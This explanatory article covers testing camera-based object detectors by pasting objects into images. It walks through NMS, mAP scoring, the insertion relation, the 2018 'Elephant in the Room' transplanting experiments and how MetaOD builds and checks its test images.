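# Testing camera-based object detectors by inserting objects into images

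## Object detectors, missing ground truth and the insertion relation

An object detector is a program that locates things in a photograph. Given a street scene, it returns a labelled rectangle around each car, pedestrian or traffic light it finds. Engineers build detectors into self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems, so they need ways to find out when a detector fails. One way is to paste an extra object into an empty part of a photograph and check whether the detector still finds everything else. Adding a dog on the right of the street doesn't change the car parked on the left, so the detector's output for the car should stay the same. This test is attractive because nobody has to mark the correct answer on the photograph first.

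### What a detector returns

For every object it reports, a detector outputs a box (four numbers that define a rectangle in the image), a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The user chooses a threshold, and the detector drops every box that scores below it. A small change in score can therefore add an object to the final list or remove it. For example, if a car scores 0.51 in one photograph and 0.49 in a nearly identical one, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports the car only in the first.

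Two boxes around the same object rarely coincide exactly. The standard measure of how well they agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is shifted 10 pixels to the right, the original and shifted boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. With a box of 20 by 20 pixels, the same shift leaves 200 shared pixels out of 600, an IoU of only 0.33. An error of a few pixels therefore matters much more for a distant pedestrian, whose box is small, than for a nearby truck.

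A detector first generates far more boxes than there are objects, often several around the same car. Many detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which Henderson and Ferrari (2016) describe in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*. For a given class, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, for example 0.3. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box not yet kept or deleted, until none are left.

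A change to one box's score can make NMS delete another box that it does not touch. For example, three people stand in a row and the detector has drawn boxes A, B and C around them, scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. B overlaps both its neighbours heavily, while A and C do not touch. NMS keeps A, deletes B because of A, and then keeps C, since the only box that could have removed C is already gone. If A's score drops to 0.75, NMS processes B first and deletes both A and C because of it. Henderson and Ferrari cite this kind of cascade as one reason why it is difficult to train a detector through NMS.

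### Three ways of producing the boxes

Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object of any kind, then classify them. The classic example, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), is built from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Its first stage places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at each position on a coarse grid of image features, which makes about 20,000 boxes for a photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels. The network scores each box for the presence of an object and adjusts its edges, and a first round of NMS at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 candidates. The best few hundred go to the second stage, which assigns each a class and a score and refines its box. A final round of NMS and the confidence threshold then produce the list of detections. The first-stage score at each grid position is computed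 from a patch of the image 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the network used, so the score of a small box also depends on much of its surroundings.

Single-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in one pass, without first generating candidates. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known of them, YOLO, in *You Only Look Once*. The original YOLO divides the image into 7 by 7 cells, and each cell predicts two boxes, 98 in all, along with a probability for each class. The final score is the class probability multiplied by the confidence of the box. After thresholding, NMS removes duplicate boxes where several cells have detected the same large object, which raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The original YOLO computes every box from features of the entire image, which its designers considered a strength because the surroundings help to tell an object from background.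 *SSD* (2015), another single-stage design, uses a very low confidence threshold of 0.01, applies NMS within each class at an overlap of 0.45, and keeps at most 200 boxes per image.

Transformer detectors go back to DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* as a way to do without NMS. A convolutional network condenses the image into a grid of features. A transformer, a type of network in which every element can use information from every other, processes the grid and fills a fixed number of slots, called object queries. Each slot outputs either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot and pushes all the others towards "no object", so the network learns not to report the same car twice. The slots exchange information with one another and with the whole image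 before the network predicts the final boxes. A score threshold can still be used to filter which boxes the user gets.

Convolutional detectors no longer always need NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLO26, a convolutional single-stage detector that by default runs without NMS and returns at most 300 boxes. It also has an optional second output that uses NMS and is slightly more accurate but slower. According to Jocher and colleagues, most convolutional detectors still depend on NMS, so the cascade described above could still occur in much of the software now in use.

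### Scoring a detector against labels

The normal way to judge a detector is to compare its boxes with ground truth, the boxes people have drawn around the objects in test photographs. A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object enough. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. If two boxes match the same car, the higher-scoring one counts as correct and the other as a false positive.

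Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Suppose a set of photographs contains ten labelled cars and the detector reports eight boxes, of which six are correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes low-confidence boxes, which usually improves precision and may lower recall but cannot raise it.

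Average precision (AP) compares detectors without fixing a single threshold. Varying the threshold step by step yields a series of precision and recall values, and AP is the area under the curve they form (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*). The common version first replaces each precision with the highest precision at the same or greater recall, which fills the dips in the curve. AP is calculated for one class, and its mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

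An mAP score means little without the name of the benchmark and its IoU rule. COCO, the benchmark used for most current detectors, averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, as *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) explains. A loosely placed box that passes at 0.5 fails most of the stricter thresholds. Faster R-CNN reached 78.8 on PASCAL VOC in 2015, while the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, even though they are much better detectors. mAP also summarizes results over thousands of images, so it cannot show whether a detector stopped detecting a particular pedestrian in a particular photograph.

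### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

All of these measures need labels, which are expensive. The COCO training set used for DETR has 118,000 images with about seven objects each, so people had to mark more than 800,000 boxes by hand. In software testing, an oracle is any mechanism that can decide whether a program's output is correct. For a detector, the oracle is in practice a person who marks the boxes. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) defines the oracle problem as having no oracle or having one that is too expensive to use.

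The labels in a public benchmark cover only the photographs it contains, so a company that wants to know how a detector performs with its own cameras, in its own city, on wet evenings has to collect new images and pay for new labels. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (Duran, Laurent et al., 2025) describes the same difficulty for software that locates the joints of a body in an image. One application needs only the hands and feet and another needs the whole face, so labels made for the first are rarely useful for the second.

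Metamorphic testing checks a program without needing to know the correct output for each input. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs stand in a relation that any correct program must satisfy.

Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose connections all run both ways. For a large network, nobody may know the true length of the shortest path from a to b, but it must equal the length of the shortest path from b to a. The tester runs the program once in each direction and compares the results. If the program returns 14 kilometres one way and 15 the other, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing the correct length.

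Liu and colleagues measured how much a tester loses by working without an oracle. They automatically introduced faults into five Java programs and had university students come up with metamorphic relations for testing them. A small number of varied relations caught faults about as well as a real oracle did. This is encouraging, but the programs were small and had clear specifications. Nobody has written a comparable specification for "find all the pedestrians", so a relation for a detector has to come from another source.

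### The insertion relation

When ground truth is missing, a detector can be tested against common sense about scenes. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, give an example from medicine. If a program searches a scan for lesions and someone extends the scan with an independent region, the program should still find every lesion it found before. The insertion relation is slightly stricter. Adding an object to an image, without covering anything already detected, should leave the detections of the other objects unchanged. A new box on something other than the added object therefore counts against the detector, just as a lost box does.

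Suppose a detector finds two parked cars, a cyclist and a woman on the pavement in a photograph of a street, the background image. The tester pastes a dog, the inserted object, onto an empty stretch of road and runs the detector again. The output should still contain the two cars, the cyclist and the woman. If the woman's box is gone, the detector has missed her (a missed detection). If it now reports a bench where there is only a bare wall, the bench is a spurious detection. In either case, the pair of images violates the relation.

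The relation holds only under three conditions. The first is that the inserted object must not overlap any detected object. A dog pasted in front of the woman hides part of her, and a detector that then misses her may do so because too little of her is visible. The tester can check this condition using the boxes that the detector returned for the background image, again without labels.

The comparison must also exclude any detection of the inserted object. The result is the same whether the detector recognises the dog, labels it a sheep or misses it. Some later tests also require the system to detect the inserted object correctly, including the one in *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which adapts the relation to vehicles that pool their sensor data.

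Finally, the comparison needs a tolerance for small shifts of the boxes. Any change to an image can move a box by a pixel or two, so requiring strict equality can raise many false alarms, according to the same work on pooled sensor data. A tester can instead treat two boxes as the same detection if they share a class and their IoU is high enough. If the woman's box measures 40 by 100 pixels and moves 2 pixels sideways, the IoU is still 0.90, and she would still count as detected under any sensible threshold. The exact threshold is a matter of choice, and MetaOD, the tool that turned the relation into an automatic test in 2019 and 2020, has its own formal criterion.

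The relation tests consistency, not correctness, so a detector that returned an empty list for every photograph would never violate it. A violation also doesn't show which output is faulty. Duran and colleagues say of their own tests that the system is wrong on the original image, on the modified one, or on both. The woman on the pavement may be a real person whom the detector stopped detecting when the dog appeared, or she may be a figure on a poster, in which case the first output was wrong and the second is right.

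The shortest-path relation follows from the definition of distance, so a program that violates it must be faulty. The insertion relation rests instead on a judgement about what a detector should do. The designs of YOLO and DETR don't guarantee that it holds, because both use information from the whole image to compute each box. Experiments in 2018 found that pasting an object into an image can change detections far from that object.

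## 2018: pasted objects found to change distant detections

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a photograph of a living room. They moved it a few pixels at a time all over the room, running a detector at each position. In the unaltered living room photograph, the detector had found objects including a chair, a cup and some books. With the elephant in some positions it missed the cup, in others it missed the books, and in one it labelled the chair a couch. Some of these changes happened when the elephant was well away from the affected object.

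Rosenfeld and colleagues called the procedure object transplanting and presented it as a demonstration of how detectors fail, not as a method of software testing. But they compared the detections before and after pasting the object, as a test of the insertion relation does.

### Moving an object across a photograph

COCO's labels include a mask for each object, which is the exact set of its pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues picked two random photographs from COCO's validation set and copied the pixels of a random object in one onto the other. They repeated this at every position where the whole object fit inside the picture, in steps of 10 pixels across and down. An object of 200 by 200 pixels in a photograph of 640 by 480 has 45 × 29 such positions, so one pair of photographs yields 1,305 test images. They discarded pairs in which the object was too large to move around much, or so small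 that only its surroundings could identify it. The pasted object could cover objects already in the picture, so many of these images break the first condition of the insertion relation.

The study tested five ready-made detectors, all trained on COCO: two versions of Faster R-CNN (mAP 43 and 37), two versions of Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to also outline each object (mAP 36 and 33), and a small SSD (mAP 21). The highest-scoring detector took 1.83 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card of the time, and its mAP of 43 would put it near the bottom of the YOLO26 range today.

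The detector failed in three ways as the pasted elephant moved. It detected the elephant in one place and missed it in another, or its confidence score for the elephant changed sharply. It also changed the elephant's class, labelling it a chair at one position. The third failure, the one that matters for the insertion relation, was non-local. Objects that the elephant did not overlap changed class, got a different box or disappeared from the output.

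In a later test, detectors had less trouble with the pasted objects themselves. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) describes pasting nine objects, including a bear, a train and an oven, into 100 fashion photographs. Four detectors reached an average precision between 50 and 65 on these objects at an IoU of 0.5. None failed dramatically overall, but their scores averaged only 6 for surfboards and 23 for ovens. The experiment did not measure how the pasted objects affected the detection of anything else in the photographs.

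The randomly generated images of 2018 also produced many spurious detections. In a photograph of hot dogs on a table, the strongest detector recognised a pasted keyboard with high confidence, but labelled a hot dog partly hidden by the keyboard as a sandwich and a doughnut. When the keyboard was moved, the detector reported a couch under the table and a teddy bear in place of another hot dog. After a bear was pasted into a different photograph, it reported a kite, a knife and a mobile phone. Rosenfeld and colleagues sorted their results by the number of new classes that appeared after the insertion and printed only a handful, so these examples show how bad the errors can get but can't be used to estimate their frequency.

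Detectors may make errors when an elephant is pasted into a living room because their training photographs never combined the two. Rosenfeld and colleagues considered this and also tried copying an object to a new place within its own photograph. They did so for four randomly picked photographs, using the strongest detector, and errors appeared again. The detector labelled the foot of a cow near a television as a remote control, and the bottom of a partly covered plant, with a person's hand nearby, as a handbag or a cup. So the errors do not require an unfamiliar combination of classes. But this is weak evidence about distant objects, because the test used only four photographs and the errors described are in objects that are partly covered or have something suggestive next to them.

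They also uploaded a couple of their images to Google's online vision service, which reads text in pictures. The service read a sign as "dog bi" with a keyboard in one position and as "La Cop" with the keyboard in another, though the keyboard was far from the sign both times.

### The matching score

To measure the effect, Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a number for how much the detections had changed. They paired the boxes found before the insertion with those found after it, allowing only pairs of the same class, and chose the pairing with the greatest total overlap. The matching score is then

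S = (sum of the overlaps of the matched pairs) / max(detections after − 1, detections before)

and its highest value is 1. The "− 1" allows for the box on the inserted object, which has no counterpart in the original photograph.

Suppose the detector finds a chair, a cup and a book in the original image. After the elephant is pasted in, the detector finds the elephant, the chair with an overlap of 0.95 and the cup with an overlap of 0.90, but not the book. There are three detections before and three after, so the denominator is max(3 − 1, 3) = 3, and S = (0.95 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.62.

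The subtraction can hide a spurious detection if the detector misses the elephant. If the chair, cup and book keep exactly the same boxes, and the detector misses the elephant but reports a kite that isn't there, it has four detections. The denominator is max(4 − 1, 3) = 3 and S = 3/3 = 1, a perfect score, because the one detection subtracted for the elephant cancels out the kite. Had the detector also found the elephant, there would have been five detections and S would have been 3/4. Missed elephants were common in the living-room images, so the score may well have hidden some spurious detections. A tester can avoid this by using location to identify and remove the inserted object's box, and subtracting nothing if there is no such box.

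S also depends on how crowded the scene is. If the detector loses one object out of three, S is at most 0.67, but if it loses one out of ten, S can still be 0.9. Losing the detection of one pedestrian on a busy street therefore barely lowers S.

### How often other detections changed

For their statistics, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 images and a finer step of 5 pixels. They report the average percentage of positions at which the inserted object affected the other detections, for several values of a matching threshold:

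| Positions counted | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All positions, ignoring class labels | 6.6% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| Inserted object covers at most 20% of any detected object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Inserted object covers no detected object | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

The bottom row most closely matches the insertion relation. Its figure at a threshold of 0.5 is 4.5%, less than a quarter of the figure for all positions, so most of the problems occurred where the inserted object covered something. MetaOD avoids such positions from the start.

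The same row rises from 4.5% to 22.4% when the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.99, because at 0.99 even a tiny shift in a box counts as a change. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves one pixel sideways, its IoU with the old box is 9,900/10,100, or 0.98. That is below the threshold, though the shift would make no difference to a driver or a robot. To count as a change, the box has to move about 3 pixels at a threshold of 0.95 and 33 pixels, a third of its width, at 0.5. So the figures at 0.99 consist largely of boxes that shifted slightly, and those at 0.5 largely of objects that were lost, relabelled or badly misplaced. Ignoring class labels lowers the figure from 20.6% to 15.9% at 0.5 but makes almost no difference at 0.99, which fits this reading.

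The paper defines the threshold in two ways. In the text, a position is affected if S falls below the threshold. In the table's caption, the threshold is the smallest overlap at which two boxes match, and a position is affected if any of the original detections changed. In the example with the missing book, S is 0.62, so at a threshold of 0.5 the position is affected under the caption's definition but not under the text's. If the text is right, the 4.5% leaves out many positions where the detector lost one object out of several.

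The table establishes that non-local effects occurred without any covering, but the 4.5% is also a poor basis for estimating how often they occur in general for other reasons. Two positions 5 pixels apart give nearly the same image, so the thousands of positions provide much less evidence than thousands of independent tests would. If the inserted object had a non-local effect at every position in one photograph and none in the other 28, the average would already be 3.4%. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not give the spread between photographs or name the detector behind these statistics.

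### Why a distant detection might change

Rosenfeld and colleagues offer six explanations, several of which they expect to share a cause. The most obvious is partial occlusion. The keyboard hid part of a hot dog, and the detector classified the visible part as a doughnut. Occlusion probably accounts for much of the difference between 20.6% and 4.5%. It can't directly explain a change in the detection of an object that the inserted one doesn't cover, and the detectors handled partly hidden objects well in many of the 2018 images.

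The pasting itself may also be a cause, because copying an object by its mask leaves an abrupt edge of a kind that is rare in photographs. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) showed in *Cut, Paste and Learn* that detectors can pick up on such edges. They trained Faster R-CNN on images of groceries pasted into indoor scenes, then tested it on real kitchens. The detector reached an mAP of 65.9 with unsmoothed edges. It reached 73.7 when they included several copies of each scene that differed only in how they had smoothed the edges, because the edges no longer helped the network to find the objects. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) found no such benefit, with an average precision on COCO of 50.0 whether or not the edges were smoothed.

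Both of those results concern training on pasted images, so they don't establish whether the edge around a pasted elephant can make a detector miss a cup on the other side of the room. A direct test would repeat the transplanting with smoothed edges and count the non-local effects again, which Rosenfeld and colleagues did not do.

The third explanation concerns pooling, in which a convolutional network shrinks its grid of features, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. A tiny shift of the image can drastically change such a network's output. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace this known weakness to such shrinking. It violates the sampling theorem, the rule for how finely one must sample a signal to preserve its detail.

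Detectors have the same weakness. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each COCO photograph on a black background in four positions at most one pixel apart. They calculated average precision (at an IoU of 0.5) twice, once using the best position for each photograph and once using the worst. The gap was 5.1 points for RetinaNet and 8.1 for CenterNet, both single-stage detectors, and 6.4 for Faster R-CNN. Blurring the features before each downsampling step narrowed the gap by only about 30% in the two detectors they retrained that way, so pooling explains at most part of the gap.

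This could well explain why the elephant's own label changed as it moved. It explains less about the cup, which stayed on the same pixels throughout. Pooling can worsen a change in the features around the cup, but something else must first spread that change from the elephant.

Learned context is a more plausible explanation for the distant effects. Detectors learn from photographs in which cups stand on tables and keyboards lie near people, so a pasted elephant might lower the network's confidence score for a cup. Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed a case consistent with this, in which one detector reported a person only when the pasted keyboard was nearby. The copying test is some evidence against this explanation, at least if context means which classes appear together, because copying an object within its own photograph adds no new class.

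Detectors still depend on context. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) took photographs with one labelled object and replaced everything around it with another natural scene. Across Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three transformer detectors, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%. The trend persisted when they varied the blending, so pasted edges don't fully explain it. It also appeared, more weakly, in unaltered COCO photographs, where average precision was 23% to 35% lower for objects in the least typical scenes than for those in moderately typical ones. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects, because the detector had often produced no suitable box at any score.

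Replacing the whole background is a much bigger change than adding one object, so these numbers give little information about how often an insertion would cause a miss. They do show that a current detector's output for an object can depend heavily on what surrounds it. From 2019 onwards, researchers debated the separate question of whether this dependence is an error, partly by altering distant regions of images.

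### A chain reaction in non-maximum suppression

The fifth explanation is the NMS cascade, which does not depend on context. The inserted object can start it by covering part of one object in a row. Suppose three parked cars, A, B and C, have boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide and starting 40 pixels to the right of the one before. Neighboring boxes share 60 pixels of a combined width of 140, an IoU of 0.43, while A and C have an IoU of only 0.11. The scores are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, and NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box it has kept is above 0.3.

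Before the insertion, the output contains A and C. The tester pastes a dog over the leftmost 30 pixels of car A, and the score of A drops to 0.6. B now scores highest, so NMS keeps it and deletes A and C. Car C disappears from the output even though the dog is 50 pixels away from it. A fourth car, D, that NMS previously deleted because of C would now appear in the output, since B hardly overlaps it.

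A long chain reaction needs a row of similar objects that overlap in the image, such as parked cars or a crowd, so it can't reach a cup standing alone. Bodla, Singh and colleagues write in *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code* (2017) that detectors apply the final NMS to each class separately, so a chair's box can't delete a cup's. The earlier NMS round in Faster R-CNN ignores class, but it deletes only boxes that overlap almost completely.

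NMS also can't start the chain reaction if the boxes around the dog overlap none of the reported boxes and all the other candidates keep the same scores and positions. It will then keep the same original boxes as before, since every box it deleted still overlaps a higher-scoring one. For the 4.5% of positions where nothing was covered, some score or box must have changed earlier in the network, though NMS may have amplified that change. Detectors that run without NMS avoid this particular chain reaction.

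### Features from outside the box

Rosenfeld and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, feature interference, and suggest that it may be the root cause of most of what they saw. A two-stage detector classifies an object using the features inside a rectangle, which also contains background and perhaps part of another object. Each feature also depends on a patch of the image, its receptive field, which may extend far beyond the rectangle. The network combines all of this into one decision about the object.

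The receptive fields are large enough for the explanation to work. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated them for standard versions of networks that the 2018 detectors were built on. The receptive field is 315 pixels across for MobileNet, which the SSD used, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet. COCO photographs are usually 640 pixels on their longer side, so in the two larger networks a single feature can depend on the entire picture. Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine, in *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, that by the top of the network everything is connected to everything else.

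The connection between distant parts of an image can be weak, though. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly along a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the field has real influence. A distant elephant should usually change a cup's score very little, but that may be enough to change whether the cup is detected if its score was close to the threshold.

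Rosenfeld and colleagues' evidence for feature interference is an experiment on one image, in which a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. They first set every pixel outside the cat's box to zero, and the label remained "zebra". When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Finally, they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

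The second step shows that background inside the box caused the wrong label, and the last step shows that pixels outside the box can also change the class. Only the last step is relevant to the non-local effects, and it is rather artificial. A cat on a black rectangle surrounded by noise resembles nothing in the training data, and filling the rest of the picture with noise changes it far more than pasting in one object does. The detector was YOLOv3, which was not among the five in the main experiments and which makes its final classification from a single cell of a feature grid, without pooling over a rectangle. So feature interference is possible, but the experiment does not show that it made the cup disappear from the living room.

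More recent work makes it more likely that pixels outside an object's box affect its detection in ordinary images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reports that removing one seal from a photograph of ice sometimes raised YOLOv9's confidence in another, a non-local effect in the opposite direction, but does not say how often this happened. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels sufficient to produce a detection when the rest of the image is masked. In 62% of cases, some of those pixels lay outside the object's box. A pasted object could therefore cover pixels that the detector relies on for the cup without touching the cup's box, and the insertion relation's first condition would not rule out that position.

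## 2019 to 2020: how MetaOD makes and checks its test images

Rosenfeld and colleagues placed an object at every position on a grid and ran the detector each time, which can take more than a thousand runs for one pair of photographs. Shuai Wang and Zhendong Su released MetaOD in 2019 and presented it at a software engineering conference in September 2020. MetaOD instead selects an object that suits the photograph, inserts it where an error is likely, and automatically checks whether the detector has failed. It needs only the detector's output, so it also works on commercial services whose networks outsiders can't inspect. Wang and Su used it to find tens of thousands of failures in commercial and open-source detectors.

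### The relation as a formula

Let D(i) be the detector's output on a background image i. It is a set of tuples, one for each reported object, and each tuple holds a class, a box and a confidence score. Placing an object o at position C in the image gives a new image i′. If t is the tuple that the detector returns for o itself, the insertion relation is

D(i′) − {t} = D(i)

In the street scene with two cars, a cyclist and a woman, the right-hand side of the relation has four tuples. After the tester pastes in a dog, the detector should return five tuples, and removing the dog's tuple should leave the original four. The relation applies to any object placed where it covers nothing already detected, so one unlabelled photograph can supply many tests. For example, ten objects at 20 positions each give 200 tests.

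The equation would almost never hold exactly, because any change to an image slightly shifts the scores and boxes. MetaOD therefore needs a looser definition of "equal".

### Equality as an mAP of 100%

Wang and Su based their definition on the usual way of scoring detectors. They treat the detector's output on the background image as ground truth, remove the inserted object from its output on the new image, and calculate the mAP of the remaining detections. Any result below 100% is a violation. No person drew these boxes, so the mAP here measures how consistent the detector's two outputs are, not how accurate it is.

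This definition tolerates small shifts, since a box only has to overlap its earlier counterpart by more than the metric's limit, an IoU of 0.5 for PASCAL VOC. It also tolerates most changes in confidence because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, AP depends on the order of the detections and not on their scores. Suppose the reporting threshold is 0.5 and a car's score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when the dog appears. MetaOD registers no change unless a spurious car detection now ranks above the correct one.

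Requiring an mAP of exactly 100% avoids a weakness of the 2018 matching score, which barely fell when a detector lost one object in a crowded scene. If a detector loses one pedestrian out of ten, the AP for that class is at most 90%. Averaging over several classes can raise the mAP, but it stays below 100%, so the image still fails.

### Spurious detections that the criterion lets through

The criterion treats missed and spurious detections differently. To calculate AP, the evaluation software sorts the boxes by confidence and updates precision and recall after each one in order. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives a worked example. Suppose the detector found two cars in the background image. After the insertion, it scores them 0.9 and 0.6 if it still finds them. The table shows four possible outputs, with the inserted object's box already removed.

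| Output on the new image | AP for cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars | 1.00 | passes |
| Only the car at 0.9 | 0.50 | violation |
| Both cars and a spurious car at 0.7 | 0.83 | violation |
| Both cars and a spurious car at 0.4 | 1.00 | passes |

With one car missing, recall stops at 0.5, so the curve covers half of the recall axis and the area under it is 0.5. With the spurious car at a confidence of 0.7, the wrong box ranks between the two correct ones. Precision is 1 when recall reaches 0.5 and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. With the spurious car at 0.4, the wrong box ranks after both correct ones. Recall reaches 1 while precision is still 1, so the area stays at 1 despite the extra box.

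A class gets an AP of 1 exactly when all its earlier boxes appear in the new output and no unmatched box of that class scores higher than the lowest-scoring of them. The criterion therefore catches every missed detection, but it catches a spurious detection only if that detection scores higher than at least one correct detection of the same class. A car relabelled as a truck always counts as a violation because the car class is missing a box.

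Software packages calculate AP in several ways, and Padilla, Netto and da Silva note in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that different interpolations give different results. PASCAL VOC used to average the precision at 11 evenly spaced recall levels and now uses all the data points, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). COCO uses 101 levels, according to *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020). The choice does not change MetaOD's verdict. With 11 levels, the missed car gives 0.55 instead of 0.50 and the spurious car at 0.7 gives 0.85 instead of 0.83, both still violations. The spurious car at 0.4 still gives 1.

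The criterion is weakest in sparse scenes, where it can miss even very confident spurious detections. If a photograph contains one woman, whom the detector scores at 0.95, the detector can also report a person on a bare wall at 0.90 and still pass. In a crowd where the lowest-scoring pedestrian gets 0.52, the same spurious detection would be a violation.

A tester could close this gap without running the detector again by also calculating the mAP in the other direction, treating the new output as the ground truth and scoring the background's output against it. The background's output has no box to match the spurious car at 0.4, so recall reaches only 2/3 and the image fails. Requiring 100% in both directions would catch every spurious detection as well as every miss.

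### Classes absent from the background image

A spurious detection can also pass, whatever its score, if its class is missing from the background's output. Suppose the detector finds a chair and a cup in a living room and, after the insertion, also reports a kite. The background's output contains no kites, so calculating recall for that class would mean dividing by zero. The evaluation software has to either leave the class out of the mean or give it an AP of 0. Leaving it out gives an mAP of (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the image passes, while counting it as 0 gives (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 and the image fails.

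Wang and Su describe their measure as the PASCAL VOC metric and cite *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) for it. Open Images has about 9 million photographs, and people have checked each one for only some of the possible classes. A detector that reports an unchecked class may well be right, so the benchmark uses a modified PASCAL VOC metric that ignores such classes, as *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges* (2021) describes.

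That rule makes sense for incomplete labels but would suit an insertion test poorly. If the detector reports no kite in the background image but reports one after another object is inserted, its output has really changed. If MetaOD applies the Open Images rule, it ignores every spurious detection of a class that was not already in the picture. Several of the spurious detections of 2018 were of this type. Scoring in both directions would catch these too, since the kite would then be a ground-truth box with no match.

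### Removing the inserted object's detection

MetaOD excludes the detector's predictions on the inserted object before it compares the outputs. Its formula subtracts a single tuple, but the tester first has to identify that tuple, and class alone is an unreliable guide. If the inserted object is a car and the street already has two, the output contains three cars, and removing the wrong one makes it look as if the detector missed a car. If the detector labels an inserted dog as a sheep, a search for the dog class won't find it.

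Location is a better guide, but the detector may draw more than one box around the inserted object. If it reports both "car" and "truck" for an inserted van, for example, the tester has to remove both boxes.

A leftover box on the inserted object can produce a false alarm. Suppose the background image has two cars, detected with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the detector draws two boxes on an inserted car. If the tester removes only one of those boxes and the other scores 0.95, the detections, ranked by score, are wrong, correct, correct. The AP is 2/3, and MetaOD would report a violation even though the detector still finds both original cars. This is more likely when the inserted object belongs to a class already in the scene, and MetaOD's method of choosing objects favours such classes.

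### Cutting out and choosing the object

MetaOD first collects objects by cutting them out of other photographs. It uses YOLACT, an instance segmentation network, which marks each object's pixels as well as its box. MetaOD therefore needs no hand-drawn masks, unlike the 2018 experiments, which relied on COCO's labels. The network is fast but not especially accurate. *YOLACT* reports 33.5 images per second and an mAP of 29.8 on COCO for the base model. Some cut-outs will therefore lack a leg or include part of the wall behind the object.

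To remove poor cut-outs, MetaOD discards the smallest 90%, because small ones contain little detail and look blurred when enlarged. But size is only a rough measure of quality. For example, a close-up of a man whose lower half is hidden behind a table gives a large cut-out of half a man, which would look unrealistic on a pavement.

MetaOD next chooses an object to insert into each background image. It compares the cut-outs with the objects already in the scene and gives priority to those that look similar, so a street full of cars tends to get another car. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose objects at random, and so inserted an elephant into an image of a living room.

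MetaOD measures similarity with an average hash, a short code that summarizes a picture's pattern of light and dark. The common form of this hash shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey pixels, calculates their average brightness, and writes 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Two pictures are similar if their 64-digit codes differ in few places. For example, if the codes for a cut-out and a parked car differ in 6 places, they match in 58 of 64, or 91%.

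The average hash is quick to compute and needs no trained network, but it doesn't encode what an object is. A white refrigerator and the back of a white van can have nearly the same hash, while the same car photographed from the front and from the side can have very different ones. Choosing an object by its hash therefore makes it more likely, but not certain, that the object suits the scene.

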